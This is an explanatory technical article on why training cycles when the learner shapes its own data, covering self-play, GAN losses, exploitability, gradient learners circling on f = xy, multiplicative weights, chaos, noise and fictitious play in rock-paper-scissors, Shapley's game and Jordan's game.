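# Diagnosing persistent cycling in training when the environment reacts to the learner

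## What it means for training to cycle

Training is cycling when the learner keeps returning, at regular or irregular intervals, to something close to its earlier behaviour without settling. The problem arises mostly where the learner changes the data it learns from. For example, game-playing programs practise against copies of themselves. In generative adversarial networks (GANs), a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Companies retrain recommendation systems on clicks that those systems' earlier recommendations helped produce.

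In most training, the environment does not react to the learner. Someone collects a fixed dataset and adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures the model's error on that data. The loss fluctuates from step to step, but if it falls from 0.9 at step 1,000 to 0.4 at step 2,000, the model has improved at the same task, because both losses refer to the same examples.

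In the other kind of training, the learner acts, the environment reacts, and the learner trains on the reaction. A reactive environment is a source of training data or reward that changes in response to the learner's current behaviour, and the plainest example is an opponent that is also learning. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) presents the two kinds of training as short algorithms. In both, an agent looks for a change that improves its result against some opponent, adopts the change, and repeats. The only difference is that ordinary optimisation keeps the same opponent throughout, while self-play uses the agent's own latest version. Self-play scores at step 1,000 and step 2,000 therefore come from different contests and can't be compared directly.

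Whether self-play makes progress depends on the game. In a transitive game, every agent has a single rating and the difference in ratings decides the result, so if each new version of an agent beats the last, it also beats all the earlier ones. Chess is close enough to transitive for self-play to work well. In a non-transitive game, A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game in the class they studied splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they remark that few games are purely one or the other.

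### Rock-paper-scissors between two players who adapt

If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player gains whatever the other loses. Suppose Ann always plays rock and Ben always plays paper. Ann loses every round, so she changes to scissors, and her score per round goes from −1 to +1. Now Ben loses every round, so he changes to rock. Ann then moves to paper, Ben to scissors, Ann to rock and Ben to paper, and they are back where they began.

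The cycle took six changes, and each raised the score of the player who made it by two points, the largest gain the game allows. Neither player made a mistake, because every change was a best response, which is the behaviour that scores highest against a fixed opponent (or, for a model trained on data, against a fixed data distribution). The gains added up to twelve points, but each lasted only until the other player moved.

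Learners that change gradually also cycle. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, evolved two populations of 20 players for 256 generations. Each player had a probability of playing rock, paper or scissors, and players who scored well against the opposing population had more offspring. At generation 120, the second population's best player always chose paper. Within five generations, the first population's best player mostly chose scissors. The second population then converged on rock, which drove the first population's best player to 90% paper by generation 140. Around generation 165, the second population's best player was back at 91% paper. Selection had favoured the better players in all 45 generations, but this didn't guarantee that the latest players could beat their ancestors.

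A single learner can cycle in the same way when it trains against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that training a learner against only its own latest version is effective in transitive games but prone to cyclic learning patterns in non-transitive ones.

### Why flat losses and even win rates settle nothing

An engineer watching such a run would normally plot each player's score against its current opponent. Cartlidge and Bullock call such plots "effectively meaningless" because the opponents change from one point to the next. The curve can look the same whether a learner is improving only as fast as its opponent, cycling, or wandering with no direction.

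Win rate in self-play cannot distinguish progress from cycling, because a policy matched against an identical copy of itself must come out even. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) therefore puts 50% in every cell where a policy meets itself. The score is the same for a beginner, a master, and a player going through the same three styles for the tenth time. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), a language-model agent won nearly 50% of its games in self-play. Its results against opponents that did not learn were more informative. It won 56.59% of games against random play, and its win rate against a search program fell from 35.24% to 5.40% as the program's search budget grew.

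A flat reward can even be a sign of progress. *GameSmith* (2026), which trains language models by self-play on zero-sum games, discusses the risk that both sides become good enough to draw, as in tic-tac-toe, which leaves the reward with no signal. On a fixed set of three games, the draw rate rose from about 10% to between 25% and 31% over 200 training steps. On a large corpus of machine-generated games, it stayed between 3% and 15%.

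A GAN has two losses, and even together they don't reliably show whether training is working. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) compares runs of a classic GAN on a toy dataset. In the run that converged, the discriminator's loss fell, the generator's rose, and both levelled off. Similar curves appeared when the generator got stuck producing only part of the data's variety, and when training diverged. The diverging run had a much lower average loss than the one that converged. On a standard image dataset, *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) shows losses that oscillate without indicating whether the model is still improving. *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022) treats this as a general problem, since the loss can't be used to decide when to stop training.

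Sampling noise also makes cycling harder to identify. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, estimates each win rate from 200 rallies, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way when the rate is near 50%. A swing of three or four points could therefore be a real change of style or just noise. A policy in such a game can also look strong against recent opponents but still lose to an older style.

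### Exploitability, and two ways of reading a run

The players need a measure that does not depend on their current opponent. An equilibrium is a state in which every learner is already playing a best response to the others. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other's strategy stayed fixed. It is never negative and is zero exactly at equilibrium, as *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) sets out.

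If two players both always play rock, they draw and each scores 0. Either could score 1 by switching to paper, so exploitability is 1 + 1 = 2. If both play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, switching to paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and exploitability is 0.5. If both play the uniform mix, every reply earns 0 on average and exploitability is 0. At each of the six stages of Ann and Ben's game, the loser could gain 2 points by switching and the winner could gain nothing. Exploitability therefore stayed at 2 while the individual scores rose and fell.

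Some authors divide the total by the number of players. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a widely used software library for learning in games, calls the undivided sum NashConv and the average "exploitability", so always-rock would have an exploitability of 1. In large games, nobody can compute the exact figure. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) gives the example of a two-player form of no-limit poker, where an exact calculation would have to visit roughly 10<sup>160</sup> decision points.

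The score also depends on whether one evaluates the last iterate or the time average. The last iterate is the learner's current strategy or set of parameters, and the time average is the average over all training steps so far. Over one lap, Ann spends two stages on each move, so her time average is the uniform mix, and so is Ben's. Their averages have an exploitability of 0, although neither ever played the uniform mix.

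*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that this cycling occurs across a broad family of learning rules, in which each player favours whatever has worked best so far, subject to a penalty that usually keeps the choice mixed. The result holds in continuous time, for zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every available move. The time average of play converges to equilibrium, but the actual play almost always returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This is called Poincaré recurrence, and the next section explains the geometry. A checkpoint is a copy of the learner saved at one moment of training, so a developer who ships one is shipping a point on the orbit rather than the average.

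### Ways a run can behave in the long term

Cycling is one of several things that training can do if left to run, and some of the alternatives look very like it.

| Behaviour | Signature |
|---|---|
| Settling | Changes shrink and behaviour approaches a resting point. |
| Slow settling | The distance to a resting point shrinks too slowly to be obvious in the run observed. |
| Regular cycle | The same sequence of behaviours repeats with a fixed period. |
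| Irregular recurrence | Behaviour keeps coming back near earlier states, at varying intervals. |
| Chaos | Nearly identical starting points lead to very different paths, with no repeating pattern. |
| Drift | Behaviour keeps moving and meets old states only by accident. |
| Lengthening cycle | The order of behaviours repeats, but each stay tends to outlast the one before. |

Of the things that can be mistaken for cycling, slow convergence is the hardest to rule out. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) analysed a rule that shifts probability towards moves that have paid well and corrects for where payoffs seem to be heading. This rule converges in two-player zero-sum games with a single equilibrium. They ran it for 1,500 steps on two small games with the same step size. It was far slower in the game with a 90/10 equilibrium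 than in the one with a 50/50 equilibrium, because progress nearly stops when some move's probability is close to zero. Earlier work by Cai and colleagues showed that for any run length chosen in advance, there is a two-move game in which the last iterate is still a constant distance from equilibrium. So there is no number of steps after which failure to converge shows, for every game, that a run never will.

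Irregular cycles and drift are also easy to confuse. Cartlidge and Bullock replaced the three probabilities with small decision programs that react to the opponent's moves. The populations still cycled, though unevenly. Whenever the second population's best player switched to rock, the first population's best player switched to paper, but on two of eight occasions it switched to paper without that prompt. The experimenters then turned selection off, so that every player had an equal chance of offspring. The populations still revisited old strategies now and then, but knowing what one population was doing no longer helped to predict the other.

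Rock-paper-scissors alone can produce most of the remaining entries. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) simulated two reinforcement learners and varied only the payoff for a tie. When ties were worth 0, the learners followed regular orbits. When a tie gave one player 0.5 and the other −0.5, chaos appeared among the regular orbits. Five starting points differed by single percentage points in how often the first player chose paper, and four of them led to chaotic paths and one to a regular path. In all these zero-sum versions, the players' average payoff equalled the equilibrium payoff, with bigger swings along the way.

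Sato and colleagues then removed the zero-sum condition by scoring a tie as −0.1 for one player and 0.05 for the other. The learners cycled from rock to paper to scissors, and each stay near a move grew longer in proportion to the time elapsed. This makes the cycling hard to notice, because the longer a run goes on, the more settled it looks at any given moment.

The entries in the table can overlap. Sato's chaotic learners also cycle, because they keep returning close to where they started. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) found chaos without that kind of return in a large population choosing between two resources that get worse as more people use them, such as roads. When the agents adapted quickly, the share of the population on each road still averaged out to its equilibrium value, but a single agent's average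 might never converge. The agents also did worse on average than at equilibrium.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, drew payoffs at random and found that, for games with many possible actions, the range of conditions under which learning reaches a stable point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Random games may be a poor guide to the structured games people train on. Still, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, report that after seven decades of search nobody knows a learning rule that needs little computation per step and is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game. Convergence results exist mainly for special classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, so a run that never settles does not necessarily have a bug.

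### Cycles that come from outside

Some training curves go up and down for reasons other than the environment reacting to the learner. In *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Eichner, Koren and colleagues (2019) considered models trained on people's phones, which take part only while idle, charging and on free wireless. That mostly happens at night, whatever the model does, so English speakers in India and in America supply data at different hours. One phone-keyboard model was trained for about 1.2 million steps over four or five days, which covered only four or five of these daily cycles. Eichner and colleagues proved that alternating between even two blocks of data, "day" and "night", can slow training by an arbitrarily large amount compared with data in random order.

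Engineers also impose cycles on purpose. The learning rate sets the size of each parameter update, and *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks* (2015) proposes moving it up and down between two bounds, accepting some short-term harm for a longer-term benefit. One schedule in *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), a comparison of training methods, resets the rate after 10 passes through the data, then after 20 more, then after another 40. Performance typically drops just after each reset, so the resulting curve could look like a lengthening cycle even though the environment isn't reacting to the learner. Such schedules remain useful, and in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), cycling the rate consistently beat holding it at its peak.

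Freezing the opponent or the data source can, in principle, separate the two causes. A cycle that needs the environment's reaction will stop, while one that follows the calendar or the schedule will continue. In practice, both causes can be present at once. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studies games whose payoffs vary with the hour or the season while the equilibrium stays the same. The learners' play still recurs under this outside variation, but its time average is no longer guaranteed to match the equilibrium and can miss it even in very simple examples.

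## Why two gradient learners circle instead of settling

Ann and Ben cycled because each jumped straight to the best reply. Learners that take small steps can circle too. In the simplest example, one learner adjusts a number x to minimize the product f(x, y) = xy, and the other adjusts a number y to maximize it. Each uses its gradient to step in the direction that improves its own result fastest. The only equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0, where neither learner can change the product by moving alone.

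Suppose both numbers start positive. The first learner lowers x until it is negative. A large y now hurts the second learner, who lowers y until it is negative too. The first learner then does better by raising x, and once x is positive, the second does better by raising y. Both numbers are positive again, and the sequence starts over.

### A circle in theory, a spiral in practice

In continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps, x changes at rate −y and y changes at rate x. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², therefore changes at rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0. The pair stays at its starting distance from equilibrium and completes a circle every 2π units of time.

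Real training takes steps of finite size η. If both learners update at the same moment, the new values are x − ηy and y + ηx. Their squares sum to (1 + η²)(x² + y²) because the cross terms cancel, so each step multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + η²). The distance grows because each step moves along a tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it. At η = 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but a full turn takes about 63 steps and adds 37%, and 1,000 steps multiply the distance by about 145.

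Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. At η = 0.01, the distance still grows by about 3% per turn. If step t has size 1/√t, a common schedule, the distance after n steps is exactly √(n + 1) times the starting distance. If step t has size 1/t, the distance levels off at about 1.9 times its starting value, and the pair keeps circling, but more and more slowly.

The order of the updates matters more. If the second learner waits for the new x before changing y, x² + y² − ηxy stays exactly constant, which confines the pair to an ellipse for any η below 2. At η = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, with its widest radius about 5% longer than its narrowest. In *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved more generally that alternating learners stay within bounds and keep returning close to where they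 started if the step size is below a fixed threshold that depends on the payoffs. Their proof covers two-player zero-sum games in which payoffs are linear in each player's strategy and strategies are unbounded.

Alternating steps keep the learners from spiraling outward but don't bring them closer to the equilibrium. In one demonstration, Bailey and colleagues took 125 alternating steps from x = y = 35 with η = 0.5, and the path kept circling the equilibrium. Simultaneous steps would have multiplied the distance from it by more than a million. The researchers point out that alternating steps are common in neural network training because they avoid storing the previous parameters.

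### Separating the pull from the rotation

The same reasoning extends to any smooth game near an equilibrium. The Jacobian is a table of how each learner's rate of change responds to small changes in x and y. For f = xy, its rows are (0, −1) and (1, 0). The zeros mean neither learner's rate of change depends on its own value. The −1 and the 1 mean a higher y pushes x down, while a higher x pushes y up.

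Any Jacobian J is the sum of a symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Let z be the displacement from equilibrium. Half its squared length changes at the rate z·Jz, to which the antisymmetric part contributes nothing because its terms cancel in pairs. The symmetric part therefore moves the learners toward or away from equilibrium, while the antisymmetric part turns them around it. A single learner reducing a fixed loss has a symmetric Jacobian, so it doesn't tend to rotate. For f = xy, the symmetric part is zero, so the learners only rotate.

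The eigenvalues of J show how the two parts combine. An eigenvalue λ is the factor by which J stretches a direction. If λ is real, a displacement in that direction grows or shrinks like e<sup>λt</sup> without turning. If the eigenvalues are a complex pair a ± bi, the learners spiral, turning at b radians per unit of time while the size of the spiral changes like e<sup>at</sup>. For f = xy the pair is ±i, so a = 0 and b = 1.

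For a pair of Jacobian eigenvalues a ± bi, one simultaneous step of size η multiplies the spiral's radius by a factor whose square is (1 + ηa)² + η²b². The spiral shrinks only if a is negative and η is less than 2|a|/(a² + b²). When the rotation b is much larger than the pull |a|, doubling b cuts the largest workable step to about a quarter. A large model's Jacobian has as many eigenvalues as the model has parameters, and a single weakly damped pair is enough to make simultaneous training spiral outward.

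This analysis holds only close to the equilibrium. Farther away, nonlinearities in the game can make an outward spiral settle into a closed loop of fixed size.

### A damped game that still looks like a cycle

Now add a penalty that discourages each learner from straying far from zero:

f(x, y) = xy + (μ/2)x² − (μ/2)y²

The rates of change become −y − μx and x − μy, and the eigenvalues become −μ ± i. In continuous time, any positive μ makes the learners spiral inward. With simultaneous steps, the squared distance is multiplied each time by

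(1 − ημ)² + η² = 1 − 2ημ + η²(1 + μ²).

This is less than 1 exactly when η < 2μ/(1 + μ²). If the strengths of the two learners' damping penalties differ by more than 2, the eigenvalues become real and the learners approach equilibrium without circling.

With μ = 0.01, the step-size limit is just under 0.02. At η = 0.1 the run spirals outward, even though the equilibrium would attract the learners in continuous time. At η = 0.01 it converges, but the distance to the equilibrium halves only about every 13,900 steps, or 22 turns. In the first 1,000 steps, the run makes about one and a half turns and the distance falls by 5%, which would be hard to tell from a true cycle if the measurements were even a little noisy.

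| Damping | Updates | Step size | Distance after 1,000 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Simultaneous | 0.1 | about 145 times the start | spirals outward |
| None | Alternating | 0.1 | within about 5% of the start | circles on an ellipse |
| μ = 0.01 | Simultaneous | 0.1 | about 54 times the start | spirals outward |
| μ = 0.01 | Simultaneous | 0.01 | about 0.95 of the start | halves every 13,900 steps |
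| μ = 0.01 | Alternating | 0.1 | about 0.4 of the start | halves every 690 steps |

The step size in the fourth row is almost exactly the best fixed value for simultaneous updates, μ/(1 + μ²) = 0.009999, so a poor choice of step size doesn't explain the slow convergence. Even at the best step size, halving the distance takes about 1.39/μ² steps, so damping that is ten times weaker makes convergence a hundred times slower. Alternating updates converge much faster in this game because they tolerate a larger step size.

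### Recurrence in zero-sum games

In rock-paper-scissors, the learners adjust probabilities rather than two unbounded numbers, but they circle for much the same reason. The recurrence theorem of Mertikopoulos and colleagues rests on two properties that f = xy also has. One is that a cloud of starting scores keeps its volume as it moves, so it can never shrink to a single point. A move's score is the total payoff it would have earned so far, relative to a benchmark move. Volume is preserved because each move's payoff depends on what the opponent does and not on the player's own mix, which makes the diagonal of the Jacobian zero.

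The other property is a conserved quantity, which takes the place of x² + y² and keeps the score differences bounded. Poincaré proved in 1890 that a flow that preserves volume and stays bounded must be recurrent. Roughly, a cloud of fixed volume moving in a limited space must eventually overlap with where it has been. The theorem puts no limit on how long a return takes.

The result for learners assumes continuous time, zero-sum payoffs and exact knowledge of those payoffs, and it extends to networks of two-player games. If a two-player zero-sum game has no equilibrium that uses every move, players gradually abandon the moves that no equilibrium uses and keep circling among the rest. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three, players would drop it and keep circling among rock, paper and scissors. Players converge fully only if the game has a single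 equilibrium and each player uses just one move in it.

These learners also have low regret, which is the gap between what a learner earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned over the same period. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that converging, recurrent and chaotic learners can all have equally good regret guarantees. Low regret is therefore not evidence that training has settled.

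### Finite steps push play towards the edge

Multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule from the same family, runs in discrete steps. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of every move by e<sup>εu</sup>, where u is the payoff that move would have earned and ε is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every move, this rule moves the players away from equilibrium and toward the boundary, where some move has probability zero. The result holds even if the players use different or decreasing step sizes, and it extends to related rules and to networks of players.

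Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved the same for constant steps of up to 1/4, with payoffs between −1 and 1. The proof shows that in discrete time, the quantity that continuous-time learning conserves grows at every step except at equilibrium, by an amount that depends on how much the payoffs of a player's available moves differ. Each step adds a small error, and the errors never cancel, as in the outward spiral of f = xy.

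For any threshold above zero, play reaches a point after which at least one move, though not always the same one, has a probability below it. Play therefore eventually stops returning close to any starting point that gives every move a positive probability, so Poincaré recurrence fails. But play can still cycle. Cheung proved that in two-player zero-sum games with a single equilibrium that uses every move, if the steps are small enough, at least two of the probabilities fall almost to zero and recover infinitely often.

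*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, multiplicative weights does not stay within a reasonable range of equilibrium. Classic rock-paper-scissors doesn't meet that theorem's assumptions, but Cheung's result covers it.

### When the cycle becomes chaotic

The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules out chaos for two continuous-time learners that each adjust one number, because their joint path lies in a plane and cannot cross itself. *Non-chaotic limit sets in multi-agent learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2023) extends this result to any number of players, provided that each has two moves, each player's payoff depends on at most one other player, and the game doesn't split into unconnected parts. The payoffs can otherwise be anything. Chaos becomes possible again with extra connections between players.

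Rock-paper-scissors has two free probabilities per player, or four dimensions in total. According to Sato and colleagues, this is the fewest in which their kind of chaos can occur in continuous time. Their zero-sum learners obey a conservation law like the one that governs planetary orbits, so the chaotic paths neither approach the equilibrium nor settle on a loop. The researchers tested for chaos by measuring how fast neighbouring paths separate. In the most chaotic run, the gap grew by a factor of 2.7 about every 16 units of time. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that you can't tell from the starting point alone which kind a run will follow. This evidence comes from simulations of one family of games.

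*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) proves that when two players use multiplicative weights in discrete time, small differences in their accumulated payoffs grow exponentially, doubling within a time proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the step size. The theorem covers every two-player zero-sum game except trivial ones, in which each player has a move that is best whatever the other does. It holds while every probability stays above some chosen floor, and it requires very small steps. In rock-paper-scissors, ε must be no larger than 1/2,592, and a low floor reduces that limit further.

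Chaos in this sense means only that nearby starting points separate quickly. In f = xy with simultaneous updates and a step size of 0.1, the gap between two nearby runs doubles every 139 steps, but anyone who knows the starting point can calculate the whole spiral in advance. The theorem shows that small errors grow, not that play follows the tangled paths Sato and colleagues found.

### What noise does to the circle

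Learners rarely receive exact payoffs. In f = xy, the average squared distance from equilibrium stays constant without noise. If noise adds variance σ² per unit of time to both x and y, it rises by 2σ² per unit of time. In the damped game, it levels off at σ²/μ. With μ = 0.01, the typical distance is about 10σ, so a run that would converge without noise keeps circling at roughly that distance for as long as training continues.

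Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, studied noise in the continuous-time rules behind the recurrence theorem. They assumed that the noise affects every payoff and never dies out, and that the rule keeps all probabilities above zero. Under these assumptions, each player in any game repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to playing a single move with certainty. Play can converge only to an equilibrium in which each player uses one move. Rock-paper-scissors has no such equilibrium, so these noisy learners never settle when they play it.

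In zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every move, the formerly conserved quantity now grows without limit on average. Play takes a finite time on average to leave any region away from the boundary, but an infinite time on average to return. Cauvin and colleagues stress that these results describe averages. An individual run may come back towards the middle, and they did not prove that every run ends up at the boundary. For discrete time, *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that a randomised form of multiplicative weights does converge to the boundary in every non-trivial two-player zero-sum game. If the equilibrium itself lies on the boundary, this result requires small enough steps.

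### Limits on every learning rule

Extragradient and optimistic methods avoid the circling and converge in many two-player zero-sum games, and averaging over training can recover an equilibrium. The circling in those games therefore comes from the update rule rather than the game. Outside zero-sum games, some obstacles to convergence apply to whole families of update rules.

Hart and Mas-Colell considered "uncoupled" rules, in which a player's updates don't depend on the other players' payoffs. They constructed a game with a single, mixed equilibrium that no such rule can reach. Part of the difficulty is that in an equilibrium where everyone mixes, each player must choose exactly the proportions that leave the others indifferent, without knowing the others' payoffs. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, explain that the result also depends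 on each learner tracking only its current strategy.

Toonsi and Shamma show that learners can reach any isolated, fully mixed equilibrium (one that uses every move) with some uncoupled rule if they may keep extra internal variables, such as a forecast of where payoffs are heading. The learners must start close enough to the equilibrium, and a mild regularity condition must hold. No single rule works for every game. Toonsi and Shamma constructed pairs of games in which any rule that is locally stable around the fully mixed equilibrium of one game is unstable around that of the other.

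Milionis and co-authors dropped the requirement that rules be uncoupled and found a game with three moves per player in which no rule converges to exactly the set of equilibria. Biggar and colleagues explain that this theorem depends on two strong assumptions. First, the game is degenerate, meaning that it relies on numerical coincidences that almost no game has. Second, convergence requires that every equilibrium be a resting point, and that a single measure of progress fall at every other point and take the same value across connected equilibria.

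Without those assumptions, convergent rules do exist. One picks an equilibrium and moves straight towards it, but computing even the first step is as hard as finding the equilibrium, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a rule could converge in every game with little computation per step only if equilibria were easy to compute. They have proved this for some types of rule, but the general conjecture remains open.

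## Fictitious play and cycles of best responses

Ann and Ben each replied to the other's last move. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949 and published in 1951, players reply to the opponent's whole record instead. Each player counts how often the opponent has made each move, treats those frequencies as a fixed strategy, and plays the best response to it. Suppose Ben has played rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice. Against that mix, paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per round, while rock and scissors lose on average, so Ann plays paper. She then adds Ben's next move to her count and repeats the calculation.

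Brown meant the procedure to compute equilibria. Researchers later built versions with neural networks, which the section on opponents and training data covers. As the record gets longer, each new round changes the frequencies less, but whether play settles depends on the game.

### Frequencies that converge while the moves rotate

Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that under fictitious play, the exploitability of the players' time averages falls to zero in every two-player zero-sum game. The proof uses induction on the size of the game and considers stretches of play. If every move is a best response at some point in a stretch, no move's total score can have fallen far behind the others, which limits how far the players can be from equilibrium. If some move is never a best response, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it, for which the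 theorem already holds. In both cases the total that players could have gained grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the gain per round vanishes. The proof covers both simultaneous and alternating moves, and alternating moves appeared to converge faster in Robinson's numerical examples.

The theorem does not cover the moves themselves. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes a game of rock-paper-scissors in which both players start with rock and break ties in the same fixed order. They make the same choice every round, playing rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. Each run is two rounds longer than the one before, so the first n runs take n² rounds.

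The rotation never stops, but successive runs take up a shrinking share of the record. The run that ends at round 10,000 lasts 199 rounds, or 2% of the total. The exploitability of the time averages, calculated from Wang's formulas, is 0.044 after 900 rounds and 0.0044 after 90,000. The exploitability of the last iterate stays at 2, because both players make a predictable move in every round.

### Shapley's game, where each run outgrows the last

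In 1964, Lloyd Shapley showed that even the frequencies can fail to settle in games that aren't zero-sum. In the simplest version of his game, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The row player scores a point if the numbers match, and the column player scores if its number comes right after the row player's, with 1 coming after 3. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) notes that the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each number a third of the time.

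A profile is a list of one move per player. Writing the row player's move first, play that starts at (1,1) goes through six profiles:

(1,1) → (1,2) → (2,2) → (2,3) → (3,3) → (3,1) → (1,1)

At (1,1) the column player would do better by switching to 2. The row player would then do better by switching to 2 as well, which gives the column player a reason to move again. In fictitious play, each player switches only once the opponent's new move has become more common than the old one in the record of past play.

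This delay determines how long each run lasts. Call the lengths of the six runs r₁ to r₆, starting with (1,1), and ignore rounding for now. The row player plays whichever number the column player has chosen most often.

- At the end of r₂, the column player's 2s have just caught up with its 1s, so the row player switches to 2.
- The column player keeps choosing 2 for another r₃ rounds, which puts the 2s ahead of the 1s by r₃.
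- At the end of r₄, the 3s have caught up with the 2s, so the 3s are also ahead of the 1s by r₃.
- The column player keeps choosing 3 for r₅ rounds, and the lead over the 1s grows to r₃ + r₅.
- The column player then chooses 1 until the 1s have made up that lead, so r₆ = r₅ + r₃.

The column player's switches follow the same rule, so every run is as long as the previous run plus the run three places back. If each run is g times as long as the one before, then g³ = g² + 1, whose only real root is about 1.466. A full lap contains six runs, so each lap takes g⁶ ≈ 9.9 times as long as the one before.

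Fictitious play can be simulated using only addition. The table starts from (1,1) and uses the rule that a player who is indifferent between two moves stays with the current one.

| Profile | Lap 1 | Lap 2 | Lap 3 | Lap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 29 | 315 | 3,148 |
| (1,2) | 2 | 44 | 463 | 4,615 |
| (2,2) | 4 | 66 | 680 | 6,765 |
| (2,3) | 7 | 98 | 998 | 9,916 |
| (3,3) | 12 | 145 | 1,464 | 14,534 |
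| (3,1) | 19 | 214 | 2,147 | 21,302 |
| Rounds in the lap | 45 | 596 | 6,067 | 60,280 |

From the fifth run on, each run is exactly three rounds longer than the rule predicts, because players wait an extra round at every tie. Those three rounds become a smaller share of each run as the runs get longer, and the fourth lap is 9.94 times as long as the third.

The frequencies keep rotating too. The row player has chosen 3 in 61% of the first 641 rounds. By round 1,419 the most frequent choice is 1, at 60%, and by round 3,097 it is 2, also at 60%. The exploitability of the time averages is 0.28 at round 1,419 and stays close to that at the end of every later run. Play completes two laps in 1,000 rounds and only five in a million. The laps would look evenly spaced on a logarithmic time axis, which a later section uses as a test.

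In both rock-paper-scissors and Shapley's game, play rotates forever in runs that get longer. The runs lengthen by a fixed amount in rock-paper-scissors, but by a fixed factor in Shapley's game. The latest run in Shapley's game therefore always makes up a sizeable share of the whole record, so it can always move the average.

Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, simulated a version of Shapley's game in which every profile on the cycle gives one player 2 and the other 1, and every other profile gives both players 0. After 100,000 steps, the first player had used its three strategies 31%, 60% and 9% of the time. After a million steps, the frequencies were 39%, 6% and 55%. But when Ganzfried tried 100,000 random starting mixtures, 33,403 ended with neither player able to gain more than 0.0001 by switching strategies. Ostrovski and van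 Strien (2013), in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play*, also note that games of this type generally have infinitely many paths that lead to equilibrium, even when a cycle attracts others. One converged run therefore doesn't show that a game has no attracting cycles.

Shapley suspected that fictitious play fails only in games that mix coordination with competition. In his own game, the players share an interest in avoiding the three profiles where nobody scores, but compete over the other six, where exactly one of them scores. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) splits the game's payoffs into a potential part, in which a single shared function captures every player's incentives, and a harmonic part, in which the incentives only circulate. Fictitious play converges when either part is played alone, so its failure in Shapley's game comes from combining them.

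### Which cycles attract

In 1993, J. S. Jordan published an example with three players who each choose heads or tails. Player 1 tries to match player 2, player 2 tries to match player 3, and player 3 tries to differ from player 1. Play cycles through HHH → HHT → HTT → TTT → TTH → THH → HHH. Exactly one player is dissatisfied at each profile in this cycle, and that player moves next.

Similar counting gives the run lengths. When player 3 switches, player 2 waits until player 3 has played the new move often enough to cancel the lead that the old move built over the previous two runs. Each run is therefore as long as the two before it combined, as in the Fibonacci sequence. Runs grow by a factor of the golden ratio, about 1.618, and each lap takes about 18 times as long as the last.

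Shapley's and Jordan's proofs each dealt with particular games. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a test for any cycle in any finite game. They start from the preference graph, which has a node for every profile. An arrow runs from one profile to another if they differ in one player's move and that player does at least as well at the second. The arrow's weight is that player's gain. They use a continuous-time version of fictitious play in which every switch follows an arrow, so any repeating sequence of play forms a closed route through the graph.

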